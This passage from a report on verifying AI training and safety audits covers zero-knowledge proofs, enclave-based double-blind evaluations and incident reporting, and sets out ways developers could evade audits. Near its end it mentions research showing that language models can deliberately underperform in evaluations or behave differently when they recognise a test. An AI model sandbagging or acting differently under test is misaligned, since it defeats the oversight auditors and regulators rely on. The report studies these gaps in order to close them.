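Nothing ties $\Delta W$ to the records in the tree. Suppose the differences for a tiny layer are 2, −1 and 3 and the numbers in $v$ are 4, 1 and 2, so that $B$ is 13. If the company had trained on stolen records instead and got differences of 5, 0 and 1, $B$ would be 22 and the proof would still pass. The formal definition of a forgery covers only proofs that contain a signature the hospital never issued, so it doesn't cover a company that has a genuine signature but ignores the dataset. The proof is linked to the question and answer only by a hash, which doesn't prove that the model produced the answer.

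ZKPROV shows that the company holds a signed description of a real dataset and has committed to a particular model. That might be enough to check a licence, but an auditor who wants to know what the model learned from still needs a proof of the training.

### Spot checks on a frontier run

Fine-tuning takes little computation compared with pre-training, the long first run that produces a base model. The EU's AI Act uses a threshold of $10^{25}$ training operations as a test for systemic risk, and it relies on developers to report how many they used. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite an estimate by Baker and colleagues (2025) that proving a training run would multiply its cost by about 500,000. The design that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose would, by their own estimate, add only 2% to 10% to the cost.

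The developer first commits to its dataset, its starting weights and a description of the model. During training, it hashes six intermediate results per layer at every step and links the hashes in a chain. The auditor signs the end of the chain before choosing what to inspect, so the developer can't correct only the parts that the auditor will inspect.

All these hashes come from the developer, which could invent a consistent set for a run that never happened. The auditor therefore installs a passive device on the cables between the machines that hashes the traffic as it passes. The developer's committed values must later match the device's hashes.

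The auditor then issues random challenges, each naming a step and some entries in its intermediate results. The developer reloads the weights it stored for that step, reruns it and proves that the named entries are correct. If an error affects 1% of all entries, the chance of missing it when checking 4,605 random entries is $0.99^{4605}$, or about $10^{-20}$.

Rerunning a step only helps if it gives exactly the same result, and in ordinary training it doesn't. Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions can change the total. With three significant digits, 1.00 + 0.004 rounds to 1.00, and adding another 0.004 still leaves 1.00. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, and the total rounds to 1.01. Graphics processors add numbers in an order that varies from run to run, and even a tiny difference in the result produces a completely different hash. Forcing a fixed order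 slows training, and this slowdown is the only part of the 2% to 10% that the researchers measured.

| Quantity | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Slowdown from a fixed order of addition | 1.6% to 8.2% | Measured on a 7-billion-parameter model with eight processors |
| Slowdown from hashing | 0.5% to 1.5% | Estimate |
| Total slowdown for a 405-billion-parameter model | About 2% to 10% | Estimate |
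| Proof of one complete step at that size | 7 hours on 1,024 processors, about $14,000 | Estimate |
| About 10,600 challenges, mostly small | $326,000 | Estimate |
| Time to a deployable proof of concept | About 36 months | Estimate |

The 500,000-fold figure and the 10% figure describe different amounts of checking. A $100 million training run of 100,000 steps costs about $1,000 per step. At $14,000 per proof, proving every step would cost 14 times as much as the training, even though each proof already samples its entries and is about 82,000 times smaller than a complete one. The total is low mainly because the auditor checks very little of the run.

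Storage limits how far back the auditor can look. One copy of the weights takes up 810 gigabytes, so the proposed window of 100 steps needs 81 terabytes. Keeping all 100,000 steps would take 81 petabytes. The alternative is to save occasional checkpoints and replay the steps between them, which works only if the developer has also kept everything else that affected the run.

The 36-month timeline depends on solving thirteen open problems. The riskiest is proving backpropagation, the calculation of gradients, in the arithmetic that processors actually use. In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues wrote that nobody had done this even for a model with a million parameters, and that failure would force a redesign. Their design also leaves out reinforcement learning, training runs spread over several data centres, and mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each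 word. Many frontier models depend on these techniques, so a working proof of concept would not yet cover a typical frontier model. The researchers still expect a proof of concept sooner than special verification chips, which they think would take six to ten years.

### What random challenges can find

If a fraction $f$ of the steps is false, the chance that $k$ random challenges find at least one of them is

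$$P = 1 - (1-f)^k.$$

This assumes that a challenge always exposes a false step when it lands on one. As with the spot checks on a model's responses, 300 challenges have a 95% chance of finding a false step if 1% of the steps are false, but only a 0.03% chance if one step in a million is false. To have a 95% chance of finding that one step, the auditor would have to check 950,000 different steps.

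This hardly matters for rules about the size of a training run. If a developer secretly trains on twice the data it declared, half its steps must use undeclared records, and seven checks of the inputs would give an auditor a 99% chance of catching it. With 10% extra data, the auditor would need 49 checks for the same chance. But if the triage company added one undeclared record to a million declared ones, the auditor would need about 4.6 million checks.

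An auditor who knows which training step to check needs only one challenge. If the man with back pain had an earlier visit in the committed dataset, the auditor could use that record's position and the public seed to work out which steps used it. The auditor couldn't do this if the company had used the record without committing to it.

Even when a check finds an error, the cause can be ambiguous. Processors make silent errors about once in every 10,000 to 100,000 hours of operation, so a run of 10 million processor-hours would contain about 100 to 1,000 accidental errors. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues say that a single such error looks the same as deliberate tampering, and they list telling the two apart as an open problem.

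### Stolen, mislabelled and missing records

The main objection to all these proofs is that they begin with the company's own commitment. Sharma points out that a company could steal patient records, commit to them, train exactly as it declared and produce a valid proof. It could do the same with invented diagnoses. If it dropped its worst hospital's records before committing, the proof would correctly show that the model was trained on the remaining records.

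Proofs about a dataset's properties have the same weakness. *Show Me You Comply* describes ZKAudit, a system by Waiwitlikhit and colleagues. ZKAudit can prove the training of image and recommendation models and properties of their data, for example in a copyright check. But a proof can only use the information in the committed records. A company could exceed the 5% limit on medical examples and still pass by labeling some medical records "general".

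Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest running a public classifier on a random sample of the committed records inside the proof, so that the company doesn't choose the labels. This can estimate what share of the dataset a category makes up, but it can't prove that the category is absent. If the classifier finds no psychiatric records in a sample of 10,000, the auditor can be 95% confident that they make up less than 0.03% of the dataset. A dataset of a million records could still contain about 300 of them.

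If each hospital signed its records when it created them, a company could prove that every training record carried a valid signature, which would stop it from inventing or altering records. Combining this with a proof of the training steps would also close the gap in ZKPROV. The auditor would still have to trust the hospitals to record the truth. Signatures on individual records would not reveal missing ones, so the hospitals would also have to sign a total, such as 50,000 emergency visits in a year, and the company would have to account for all of them.

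Outside checks help against other kinds of cheating. A notary who receives the commitments before training prevents the company from backdating them. The device on the network cables can count the training steps, so undeclared extra training would show up as extra traffic. But such a device can't determine where the records came from or detect a run in a building where the auditor hasn't installed one.

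### Proving that records were not used

Sharma's thesis considers a bank that suspects a financial technology company of training a credit-scoring model on customer records stolen in a breach. Such a breach is realistic, since Capital One disclosed in 2019 that intruders had accessed the credit card applications of about 106 million people, including incomes and repayment histories. To prove its case, the bank would have to show an auditor the records it is trying to protect, and European data protection law may forbid that.

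In the proposed protocol, the bank publishes a commitment to its records before training begins. The company commits to its training data and later proves that it carried out each training step correctly. The protocol also establishes whether each training record is in the bank's dataset. The auditor sees no raw data from either side. Unlike encrypted matching of two lists, the protocol produces a lasting proof that a court can check months later without needing both parties online.

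An ordinary Merkle tree can prove that a record is present but not that it is absent, since the record could be at any position. Sharma uses zero-knowledge sets, which Micali, Rabin and Kilian designed to prove either. Their tree has a place for every possible record, and the binary digits of the record's fingerprint give the route to it, with 0 for left and 1 for right. In a tree with three levels, the fingerprint 101 leads right, left, then right. If that place is empty, the record is not in the set. The real tree has 128 levels and far too many places to fill in, so the method creates empty branches only when someone asks about them.

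Sharma tested the protocol on credit card data with simple regression models, using up to 256 records with 23 features each. The protocol identified every record that came from the bank and flagged no others. Proving a training step took about 3 seconds. Each membership check took 4.5 milliseconds and added 20 kilobytes to the proof, so a million records would need about 75 minutes and 20 gigabytes.

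A dishonest company could still train on stolen data and submit harmless records for the comparison with the bank. The company commits to its data twice, by column for the training proof and by record for the comparison, and the protocol doesn't yet force the two versions to match. Sharma calls closing this gap the highest priority for future work. The comparison also finds only exact copies. If the company rounded every income to the nearest hundred before training, the altered records would have new fingerprints and count as absent.

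The triage company could instead put its own training records in such a tree. It could then prove to the man with back pain that an earlier visit of his was, or was not, in the committed dataset. This proof would answer an event claim exactly, and it would be useful to people who have asked a company to erase their data. It would not show how the model ranked him on the night he was sent home.

### The model in use

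A company could prove how it trained the model it submitted for audit while serving its customers a different one. *Show Me You Comply* calls this the deployment integrity gap and compares it to the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which cars ran differently under test conditions than on the road. The triage company could prove that its audited model was trained on properly licensed records, then fine-tune it on stolen ones and send the new version to hospitals. Catching this requires evidence from the running service, such as a log that ties every ranking to the committed model, or an attestation from the hardware running the model.

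## Running safety tests inside protected hardware

Protected hardware can produce an attestation showing which model a company runs for its users. It can also run the safety test itself, which helps when the company wants to keep its model's weights secret and the auditor wants to keep the test questions secret. A company that has seen the questions might train its next model on them, deliberately or by accident.

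### Why auditors hide their questions

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a method of scoring the answers. If the questions leak into a model's training data, the model's score no longer shows how well it handles new questions. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Xu and colleagues that found strong evidence of leaked benchmark data in about half of 31 models, and work by Schaeffer and colleagues showing that leaks inflate the scores of larger models more.

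Auditors can test an open-weight model on their own machines. With a proprietary model, they usually send their questions through the company's API, where the company can read them. The company may promise not to store the questions, but it could still do so by accident. The company could instead give the auditors its weights, but as far as Trask and colleagues know, no outside evaluator has ever received a frontier model's weights to protect a benchmark.

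Some benchmark makers therefore hold back most of their prompts. The industry consortium MLCommons has a safety benchmark called AILuminate with more than 24,000 prompts in twelve hazard categories, and has released 1,200 prompts as a public demonstration set. It also keeps a reserve of prompts that no model has processed.

### How two parties share a sealed machine

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, gets its security from secret numbers that the manufacturer burns into each chip. The chip derives a private signing key from them, and the manufacturer publishes certificates for the matching public keys, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. The chip also creates a temporary key each time an enclave starts to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory, so the machine's owner could copy the memory but couldn't read it.

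Suppose an auditor has written 500 invented patients to test the triage model, and neither side will show the other its material. They could proceed like this:

1. The company and the auditor agree on a program that puts the patients to the model and releases only the scores. Both read its source code.
2. One of them rents a suitable machine and starts the program in an enclave. The machine hashes each layer of software as it loads. The chip signs these hashes, together with a public key that the enclave has just created and a random number from the auditor, which proves that the report is fresh.
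3. Each side builds the program from its source code, hashes the result, and compares it with the signed hashes.
4. If everything matches, the company encrypts its weights and the auditor encrypts the patients so that only this enclave can decrypt them. Both send them in.
5. The enclave runs the test, releases the scores with a signature, and shuts down.

Whoever rents the machine gains no advantage except the ability to switch it off. The comparison in the third step works only if building the same source code always produces an identical file. Otherwise, the hash shows that some fixed program is running, but not which one.

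Companies often want to hide part of their code as well as their weights, and hidden code could copy the questions out of the enclave. Trask and colleagues propose letting the company black out sections of code if software checks that those sections call only functions on an approved list, such as one that adds two arrays of numbers. None of the approved functions can send data anywhere.

### From the test to the user

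In this procedure the auditor learns how one model scored, but a hospital that buys the service still can't tell whether it is getting the same model. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) presents a three-step protocol that lets the auditor score the model and the customer check that it is getting the model that was audited. Each step runs in a fresh enclave.

The optional first step compresses a model that is too large for the test hardware. The company loads its model $M$ into the enclave, which stores each weight with fewer bits. The enclave then signs a statement linking the hash of $M$ to the hash of the compressed version.

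In the second step, the company sends the enclave the encrypted model, and the auditor sends the encrypted test, which the auditor and a regulator have already agreed on. The enclave runs the test and publishes a single overall result $R$ in a public log. An attestation ties $R$ to the hashes of the model, the test code and the test data.

The third step covers ordinary use. An enclave downloads the attestations from the log, loads the company's model, and stops if the model's hash differs from the one in the log. When a user sends a prompt $p$, the enclave returns the answer $x$ with a signed receipt:

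$$A = \mathrm{Sign}\big(H(M),\, p,\, x,\, R\big).$$

For the triage model, the receipt would show that a model with this hash, which scored $R$ in its audit, gave this ranking for these patient details. A company that passed the audit with one model and then served another could not produce valid receipts. The hospital could keep the receipt for any later investigation.

Schnabl and colleagues allow a company to serve the full model based on an audit of a compressed version. The attestation proves that the enclave made the compressed model from the full one, but not that the two behave alike, and a small difference in behaviour could matter a lot in a safety test. The company can avoid this problem by serving exactly the version that the auditor tested.

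### What the prototype cost

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's cloud with the open model Llama-3.1-8B. Their enclave had no graphics processor and little memory, so they compressed the model to 4 bits per weight. They ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, covering general knowledge, summaries and toxic language. Costs and speeds are given in terms of tokens, the words or parts of words that a model reads and writes.

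| Set-up | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second | Knowledge questions right | Toxic answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, compressed model | $5.80 | 1.84 | 51.4% | 2.4% |
| Ordinary processor, compressed model | $2.61 | 2.04 | 52.6% | 2.0% |
| Graphics processor, uncompressed model | $0.12 | 202 | 58.9% | 2.6% |

The enclave cost 2.2 times as much as the same run on an ordinary processor, mainly because it needed a larger machine. By Schnabl and colleagues' own prices, it cost about 48 times as much as a run on a graphics processor. They report 21.7 times, but by those prices that is the ratio for the ordinary processor without an enclave. The enclave would need 15 hours to process 100,000 tokens, compared with 8 minutes on the graphics processor.

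The enclave had no clear effect on the scores. The two compressed versions' scores differ by about as much as chance would explain with 500 prompts, so the lower knowledge score probably comes from compression and a shorter input limit. The toxicity rates of 2.4% and 2.6% differ by one answer.

### Protected graphics processors

Most of the prototype's overhead came from running a language model without a graphics processor. Schnabl and colleagues expected protected graphics processors to reduce the overhead to about a factor of five, and the overhead measured in 2026 was far lower.

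Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, compared the speed of one NVIDIA H100 processor with protection on and off. With protection off, it produced 17.7% more text per second with a 7-billion-parameter model and 21.1% more with a 30-billion-parameter one. They describe these figures as drops in throughput, but they calculated them relative to the slower, protected speed. Relative to the unprotected speed, protection reduced output by about 15% and 17%.

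Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, tested the newer B200 with a 229-billion-parameter model. Protection reduced speed by about 1.5% on four processors and 3% on eight, although standard software with poor settings lost 30% to 40% of its speed. They work for Confidential.ai, a company in this field, and they measured only speed, not whether the protection holds.

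The slowdown varies widely because protection delays each instruction the main processor sends to the graphics processor, raising the time per instruction from about 3.5 to 15.7 microseconds. Protection made a simulated step with 181 instructions take 2.4 times as long. When the researchers recorded the whole sequence once and replayed it with a single instruction, the step took only 4% longer.

Auditors who want to look inside a model can't always use this shortcut. Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, ran GLM-5.1, an open model with about 744 billion parameters, on eight protected processors, using a tool that copies out the model's internal activity as it runs. The tool has to stop at each layer, so it can't be used while replaying a recording. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) reports that protection added 6.7% to the running time in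 normal use and 33% with the tool attached. The paper's breakdown also shows that giving up the recording made a run about 3.5 times as long even without protection, so the tool adds far more time than the protection does. McCann-Sayles and Verma's company, Tinfoil, supplied the platform.

### Pilots with AI companies

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, 2024) describes the first trial with an AI laboratory, which involved Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute. The small, public GPT-2 model stood in for Anthropic's secret weights, and five rows of public biology data stood in for the institute's secret questions. The process took 28 minutes, even with everyone on the same call. Moving the data and running the model took 71 seconds, and people spent the rest of the time agreeing on what to run.

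Two years later, a trial tested a proprietary model with private prompts. In August 2026, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that outsiders had begun testing Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite in an enclave on Google's cloud. AVERI, a non-profit that works on AI auditing, used prompts from AILuminate's reserve on subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own prompts about harmful content in a local context. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that the evaluators could not see the weights and that Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the answers. AVERI's staff decrypted and graded the answers.

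The technical report gives no scores, so the pilot provides evidence about the method but not about the model's safety. Trask and colleagues disclose that the pilot also fell short of the full design. Some of Google's code stayed proprietary because rewriting it with open components would have taken too much engineering. The evaluators therefore could not inspect all of the code or confine it to approved functions. Outsiders also can't rebuild the enclave's operating system exactly, and Google's own services signed and verified the attestation.

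These gaps matter because Google owned both the cloud provider in this pilot and the model's developer, from which the evaluators were hiding their prompts. That weakens the usual argument for enclaves, which is that the cloud provider and the chip maker would have to collude to see the data and have little reason to. AVERI knew that some code was closed and accepted the arrangement. The enclave still offered better protection than a contract, since Google would have had to subvert its own system deliberately, while an ordinary interface can leak prompts by accident. A test on another company's cloud, with attestations that the auditor checks directly against the chip makers' certificates, would require much less trust in Google.

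The pilot needed only one graphics processor. Trask and colleagues say that models with more than a trillion parameters will need protected clusters, which they have not yet tried. They see legal agreements and code review as a bigger bottleneck than computing time, as in 2024.

Governments and other laboratories are also working on this. NIST's *Announcement* (2026) describes a research agreement between OpenMined and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation on evaluations in which data, models or benchmarks stay confidential. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* discusses two ways to bring AI chips into an enclave: chips with built-in protection, or a bridge from a protected ordinary processor. OpenAI said in November 2026 that it was testing private inference, in which only attested code can read a user's prompt (Miller, 2026, *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*).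 Private inference is mainly meant to protect users' data, but a service that already runs in enclaves could add audit receipts fairly easily.

### Proving the answers instead

A zero-knowledge proof can show that an answer came from a committed model without requiring anyone to trust a chip maker. The mathematics is much the same as for proofs of training, but the company only has to prove the run that produced the answer.

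These proofs have become much faster but are still slow. Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues (2026) report in *DeepProve* proving about 174 tokens a minute for GPT-2 and 86 for Google's open model Gemma 3, 20 to 60 times faster than earlier systems. Checking a proof takes 1 to 3.7 seconds. At 86 tokens a minute, proving 100,000 tokens would take about 19 hours. The protected H100 in Wang and colleagues' test, running a 30-billion-parameter model, would generate that many in two minutes, although the models and machines differ too much for a precise comparison. Spreading the work over several machines brought DeepProve up to 1,855 tokens a minute.

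Each new model design can also require new proof techniques. *OpenLLM* (Yang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by building proofs from reusable parts, one for each basic operation, which engineers can combine for different models.

Auditors who can accept less certainty can use a much faster method. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a full proof takes hundreds of seconds per question for models with billions of parameters. In the paper's scheme, the company commits to all the intermediate results of a run in a Merkle tree. It then opens a few of them along random paths from the answer back to the input, which takes milliseconds. Obvious ways of faking these results failed in tests on Llama-2-7B. Like other spot checks, the scheme can miss a single false answer, so it works best when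 an auditor asks many questions or when the penalty for being caught is high.

*Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* recommends full proofs for audits on demand. This seems right for a few disputed answers. If a hospital contests one ranking by the triage model, it is worth a few minutes of computing to get evidence that doesn't depend on a chip maker's honesty.

Full proofs are a poor fit for private benchmarks, however fast they become, because in these systems the company sees each question when it runs the model to prove the answer. The commitment prevents the company from swapping in a different model for that test, but the company can still train its next model on the questions. An auditor who wants to reuse the questions needs either an enclave or secure multiparty computation, which has far higher overhead.

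### A genuine score on a weak test

Enclaves still require people to trust the chip maker. The manufacturer vouches for each chip's key and writes the lowest layer of its software, which outsiders can't inspect. Researchers have also published attacks on such hardware, including physical ones. A company that hosts its own audit has physical access to the machine and a motive to attack it. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on hardware from several makers. An attacker would then have to break every system to fake the result, but breaking any one of them would be enough to steal the model weights or the test questions.

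Somebody also has to read the code that an attestation identifies. Miller describes a 2026 campaign in which a security researcher planted fake secrets in prompts to AI providers and watched for anyone who used the secrets. OpenRouter, a service that passes prompts to many providers, disconnected three providers, apparently including one that runs models only in enclaves. Prompts can also leak from software around an enclave or from code that nobody checked, so this doesn't show that anyone broke an enclave.

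If the hardware and the code are both sound, the company can prove that its model got a certain score on a certain test. How well that score measures safety depends on the test. If one emergency patient in a thousand has a torn artery, a random test set of 500 patients has a 61% chance ($0.999^{500}$) of including none, so the triage model could get a perfect, fully attested score and still send home every patient with a torn artery. Even for common failures, 500 prompts give only a rough estimate. If a model gives toxic answers to 2.4% of them, the true rate for prompts of that kind could be anywhere from about 1.4% to 4.1%.

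Secret questions make a weak test harder to spot. When a benchmark is public, anyone can point out that it has no questions about torn arteries, but when it is private, the public has to rely on the auditor and perhaps a regulator to notice such gaps. The auditor could let outsiders criticize the test later by publishing the questions after retiring them, and the hash in the public log would prove that they were the ones used.

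A company could also test many versions and advertise only the best score. Trask and colleagues cite a study by Singh and colleagues reporting that one laboratory tried 27 private variants on a public leaderboard and published the top scorer. A log that records every run would expose this if the company can't keep poor results out of it.

The hardest case is a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test. An enclave hides the questions from the company's staff, but the model still has to read them, and Schnabl and colleagues cite research showing that language models can deliberately underperform in evaluations. Matching hashes don't help here, because the same software can behave differently under test. Volkswagen's cars ran the same software in the emissions laboratory and on the road, so any attestations would have matched. To detect this, auditors need test questions that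 look like ordinary use, or tools that examine the model's internal activity, like the one in Pour Demain's trial.

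## Why these methods lose track of single events

A model can pass a well-designed test on attested hardware and still harm someone the next day. An investigator then needs an account of that one harm, which the methods that work for measuring error rates mostly can't supply. Many of them protect people by making the result depend as little as possible on any one record, but the investigator is looking for a single record.

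### What an incident report must establish

An investigator needs eight facts to explain what happened to the man with back pain, and no single organisation holds the records for all of them.

| Fact | Record that would settle it | Likely holder |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Timestamps of the request and the answer | Company and hospital |
| System version | Release log, with a copy of the model as it was that night | Company |
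| Input | The blood pressure and other details the model received | Company and hospital |
| Output | The ranking it returned | Company and hospital |
| Action | The nurse's notes and the discharge record | Hospital |
| People affected | Everyone that version ranked, matched with later diagnoses | Company and all its hospitals |
| Cause | A rerun of the same input on the same version, and on earlier ones | Company |
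| Remedy | A rerun of the same input on the corrected version | Company |

Even the remedy has to be checked against the single case, because a corrected model might lower the overall error rate from 2% to 1.5% and still rank this man as low urgency.

The EU asks for much the same facts about general-purpose models. According to the law firm act legal's guide *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, developers that follow the EU's code of practice must report the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model involved and the evidence available. They must also analyse the root cause, describing the outputs that led to the harm and the inputs used to generate them. The only item that explicitly allows aggregate data is patterns found in routine monitoring, such as near misses.

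### The duties to log and report

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. It specifies what the logs must contain only for remote biometric identification, where they must include details such as the period of each use and the input that led to a match. A triage company therefore has some freedom in what it logs, and could log too little for anyone to reconstruct a ranking. Developers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, but some harms take longer to surface.

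These duties haven't started yet. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that the July 2026 amendment postponed most of the chapter on high-risk systems, which includes Article 12. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, gives the same new dates for reporting serious incidents under Article 73. An online edition of the law, EU Artificial Intelligence Act's *Article 73*, still shows the original date of 2 August 2026.

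| Duty | Who must report | Applies from | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | August 2025 | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Developers of high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 (Annex III) or 2 August 2028 (regulated products) | Usually up to 15 days, less for deaths |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
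| New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 | Developers of frontier models | Start of 2027 | 72 hours |

Article 73 reports normally go to national market surveillance authorities. Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* notes that developers whose high-risk systems fall under the AI Office's exclusive authority must report to that Office instead. If the triage model counts as a medical device, the medical-device rules will govern most reports of physical harm.

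The code of practice is voluntary, but it deals with evidence more thoroughly than the other regimes. Developers must keep incident documentation for at least five years. They must also start tracking relevant information before anything goes wrong because, as act legal explains, this information is often scattered and may be overwritten by the time a developer learns of the harm.

The American state laws require much less. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) find that a report must include little more than the date of the event and a brief summary. A company could comply fully and still give an investigator almost none of the eight facts.

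### A ceiling on detecting one record

Besides capping an investigator's confidence, differential privacy limits how often a test can detect one record. Suppose a test takes a published answer and declares that the man's record is in the data whenever the answer falls in some set $S$. Let α be the false-alarm rate, the chance that the test declares this when the record is absent. The definition of ε-differential privacy applies to every set of answers, including $S$, so

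$$\Pr[\text{detection}] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\alpha.$$

At ε = 1 and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the test can detect the record at most 13.6% of the time.

A simple count reaches this ceiling. Say the investigator knows everything else about the data, including that the model ranked 30 other patients as low urgency that night, and wants to know whether the man was the 31st. The company publishes the count with Laplace noise at ε = 1. If the investigator concludes that the man was counted whenever the published number is above 32.3, the false-alarm rate is 5% and the detection rate is 13.6%, so the test misses him about six times in seven when he was counted. No other test with the same false-alarm rate could have a higher detection rate.

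Applying the definition to the answers outside $S$ gives another limit, which matters when ε is large:

$$\Pr[\text{detection}] \le 1 - e^{-\varepsilon}(1-\alpha).$$

The lower of the two limits applies. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, they allow the following:

| ε | Highest possible detection rate |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.5% |
| 1 | 13.6% |
| 2 | 36.9% |
| 3 | 95.3% |
| 5 | 99.4% |

A large ε therefore makes single events detectable, which helps an investigator find a harmed patient but equally helps an insurer find a sick one.

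Events that leave several records are easier to detect. If two datasets differ in $k$ records, changing one into the other takes $k$ single-record steps, each contributing a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$, for a total of $e^{k\varepsilon}$. Two records at ε = 1 therefore have the same ceiling as one record at ε = 2. If a faulty update sends 40 extra patients home in one night, a count at ε = 1 will almost certainly show the jump, since the noise stays within 3 about 95% of the time.

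A regulator could therefore watch noisy counts for sudden changes without seeing any patient's file. But the count wouldn't show who the 40 patients were, and some of them may urgently need a doctor.

Privacy weakens in the same way for people with many records. A chronically ill patient with 40 visits in the log is far easier to detect than someone with one. A company can prevent this by defining the guarantee so that adding or removing all of a person's visits together changes the probabilities by at most the original ceiling of $e^{\varepsilon}$.

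### Looking for the man with back pain

The other methods lose track of the man's case in different ways. In a synthetic version of the triage data, an investigator might find a 54-year-old man with back pain and a low urgency rank. The generator drew that row from a fitted model, so it can't be traced to an original record. If the company ran the generator again, the row would probably disappear and similar ones might appear. The presence or absence of a matching row therefore doesn't show whether the event happened.

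Federated evaluation leaves the real record at the hospital, which can still look it up, but an outsider sees only the hospital's score. If the hospital treated 4,000 seriously ill patients, one more error changes its error rate by 0.025 percentage points, which nobody would notice. A secure sum hides even more, since outsiders learn only the total for all hospitals and can't tell which hospital an error came from.

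A valid zero-knowledge proof can leave out the event. Suppose the company proves that its model ranked no more than 400 of 20,000 seriously ill women and 400 of 20,000 seriously ill men too low. The proof would be valid whether or not this man was among the 400 men. The company could instead prove what ranking he got, if it had committed to that night's log. But someone would first have to know that his ranking needed checking. After an unexpected harm, investigators often begin by knowing which patient was harmed but not which model, update or record to ask about.

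Signed receipts, like those in Arc and *Attestable Audits*, are the main exception. A receipt could establish which blood pressure figure the model received, but not what the nurse saw or did, or which other patients the same version ranked. Finding those patients would require a searchable collection of receipts, which would itself be a sensitive database.

### Outliers in synthetic data

Synthetic data can also fail by exposing a rare patient. In experiments summarised in *Synthetic Data* (De Cristofaro, 2023), Stadler, Oprisanu and Troncoso found that records with rare attributes, or with values that affect the range of a numerical column, remained highly vulnerable to disclosure. Suppose only one patient in the triage data had a systolic blood pressure of 260, and the generator keeps the lowest and highest value in each column. Someone who knows about this patient can then infer from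 the maximum in the synthetic data that the patient was in the real data.

Even without formal privacy guarantees, a generator doesn't reliably preserve unusual events. De Cristofaro stresses that it is hard to predict which signals a synthetic dataset will keep. An investigator who finds a blood pressure of 260 in the synthetic data can't tell whether the generator copied it from a patient's record or produced it by chance. Even a faithful copy would lack the model version and the nurse's actions if the generator never had those columns.

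Training the generator with differential privacy reduces the leak by hiding outliers. De Cristofaro argues that anyone who wants synthetic data to represent a rare group or help detect anomalies must therefore choose between privacy and usefulness. Serious incidents are often outliers, so the records an investigator most needs are often the ones a generator is most likely to hide if it was trained with differential privacy and to leak if it wasn't.

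### Conversations in large groups

AI companies face a similar problem when they study how people use chatbots. Conversations contain confessions, medical questions and company secrets, so employees shouldn't read them freely. Anthropic's Clio, introduced in 2024, has language models do most of the reading. A model summarises each conversation without identifying details. Software groups similar summaries, and a model writes a title and description for each group. Clio then drops groups with too few users or conversations, and a model checks the remaining descriptions for private information.

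The minimum size protects users, since a group of one would describe one person's conversation. It also hides rare harms. Suppose a chatbot recommends a dangerous dose of a heart drug to eight people, and the minimum is 25 (an invented figure). Clio would either drop those conversations or merge them into a much larger group with a title such as "questions about medicines". If the analysis covered a random 1% of all conversations, it would also have a 92% chance of including none of the eight.

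Google's Urania (2025) replaces these practical safeguards with differential privacy. It groups conversations with a private clustering method and extracts keywords from each group using noisy counts. A language model writes the group's description from the keywords alone. This gives users a privacy guarantee that doesn't depend on a model detecting every private detail. It also imposes the detection ceiling, so a word that appeared in only one dangerous conversation is very unlikely to reach the description.

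Both systems can still help people discover incidents that consist of many similar conversations. Anthropic has described how Clio exposed a network of accounts that used similar prompts to produce spam for search engines. Each conversation looked harmless, and the pattern showed up only across accounts. Anthropic then removed the accounts, so someone must have been able to trace the group back to its members, using records that the aggregate view leaves out.

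### Who knew what about the Hugging Face breach

The breach of Hugging Face in July 2026, during an internal evaluation of OpenAI's agents, is a real case that tests the argument. At first, neither company had enough information to explain the breach.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that the company's log held more than 17,000 events from the attack. AI agents used the log to reconstruct the timeline, identify the credentials the intruder had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. This took hours instead of the usual days. Hugging Face ran the analysis on its own machines, so neither the attack data nor the credentials left the company. The log was enough to establish most of what had happened on the victim's side, but when Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, it still didn't know which model was behind it.

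OpenAI didn't know either. It contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July, an internal alert led OpenAI to investigate unusual activity, which at first it had no reason to connect with the breach. According to OpenAI's August technical report, staff made the connection a day later, when they found Hugging Face credentials in preserved files. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the attack. Its own investigation had also found an OpenAI server's name and an account at a third company that OpenAI had been examining.

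The match depended on exact values. Two noisy counts of stolen credentials would have matched counts from many unrelated attacks, and a synthetic log would have contained invented credentials. Encrypted matching could have found the two shared credentials without either company showing its full list, but only after someone thought to compare these two companies.

| Fact | Where it came from | Who held the records |
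|---|---|---|
| When the intruder acted and what it reached | More than 17,000 logged events | Hugging Face |
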